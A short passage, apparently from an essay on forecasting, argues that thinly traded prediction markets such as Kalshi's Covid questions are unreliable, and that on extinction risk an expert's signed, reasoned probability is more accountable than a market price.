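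Thinly traded markets are less impressive. Kalshi's weekly questions on Covid averaged only $8,000 in trading. Traders on one question gave a 3% chance that German cases would exceed 35,000 in a week of December 2021, shortly before the Omicron variant arrived. Cases did exceed 35,000 that week.

The case for public numbers is therefore strong on questions like the benchmark one, where a poor forecast damages someone's record within months. It is much weaker on extinction, where neither an expert nor a trader will ever be held to account for understating the risk. On that question, an expert who signs a probability and explains the reasoning is more accountable than an anonymous trader, because readers can examine the expert's argument and ask who pays their salary, while a market price of 14% comes without an argument to examine.
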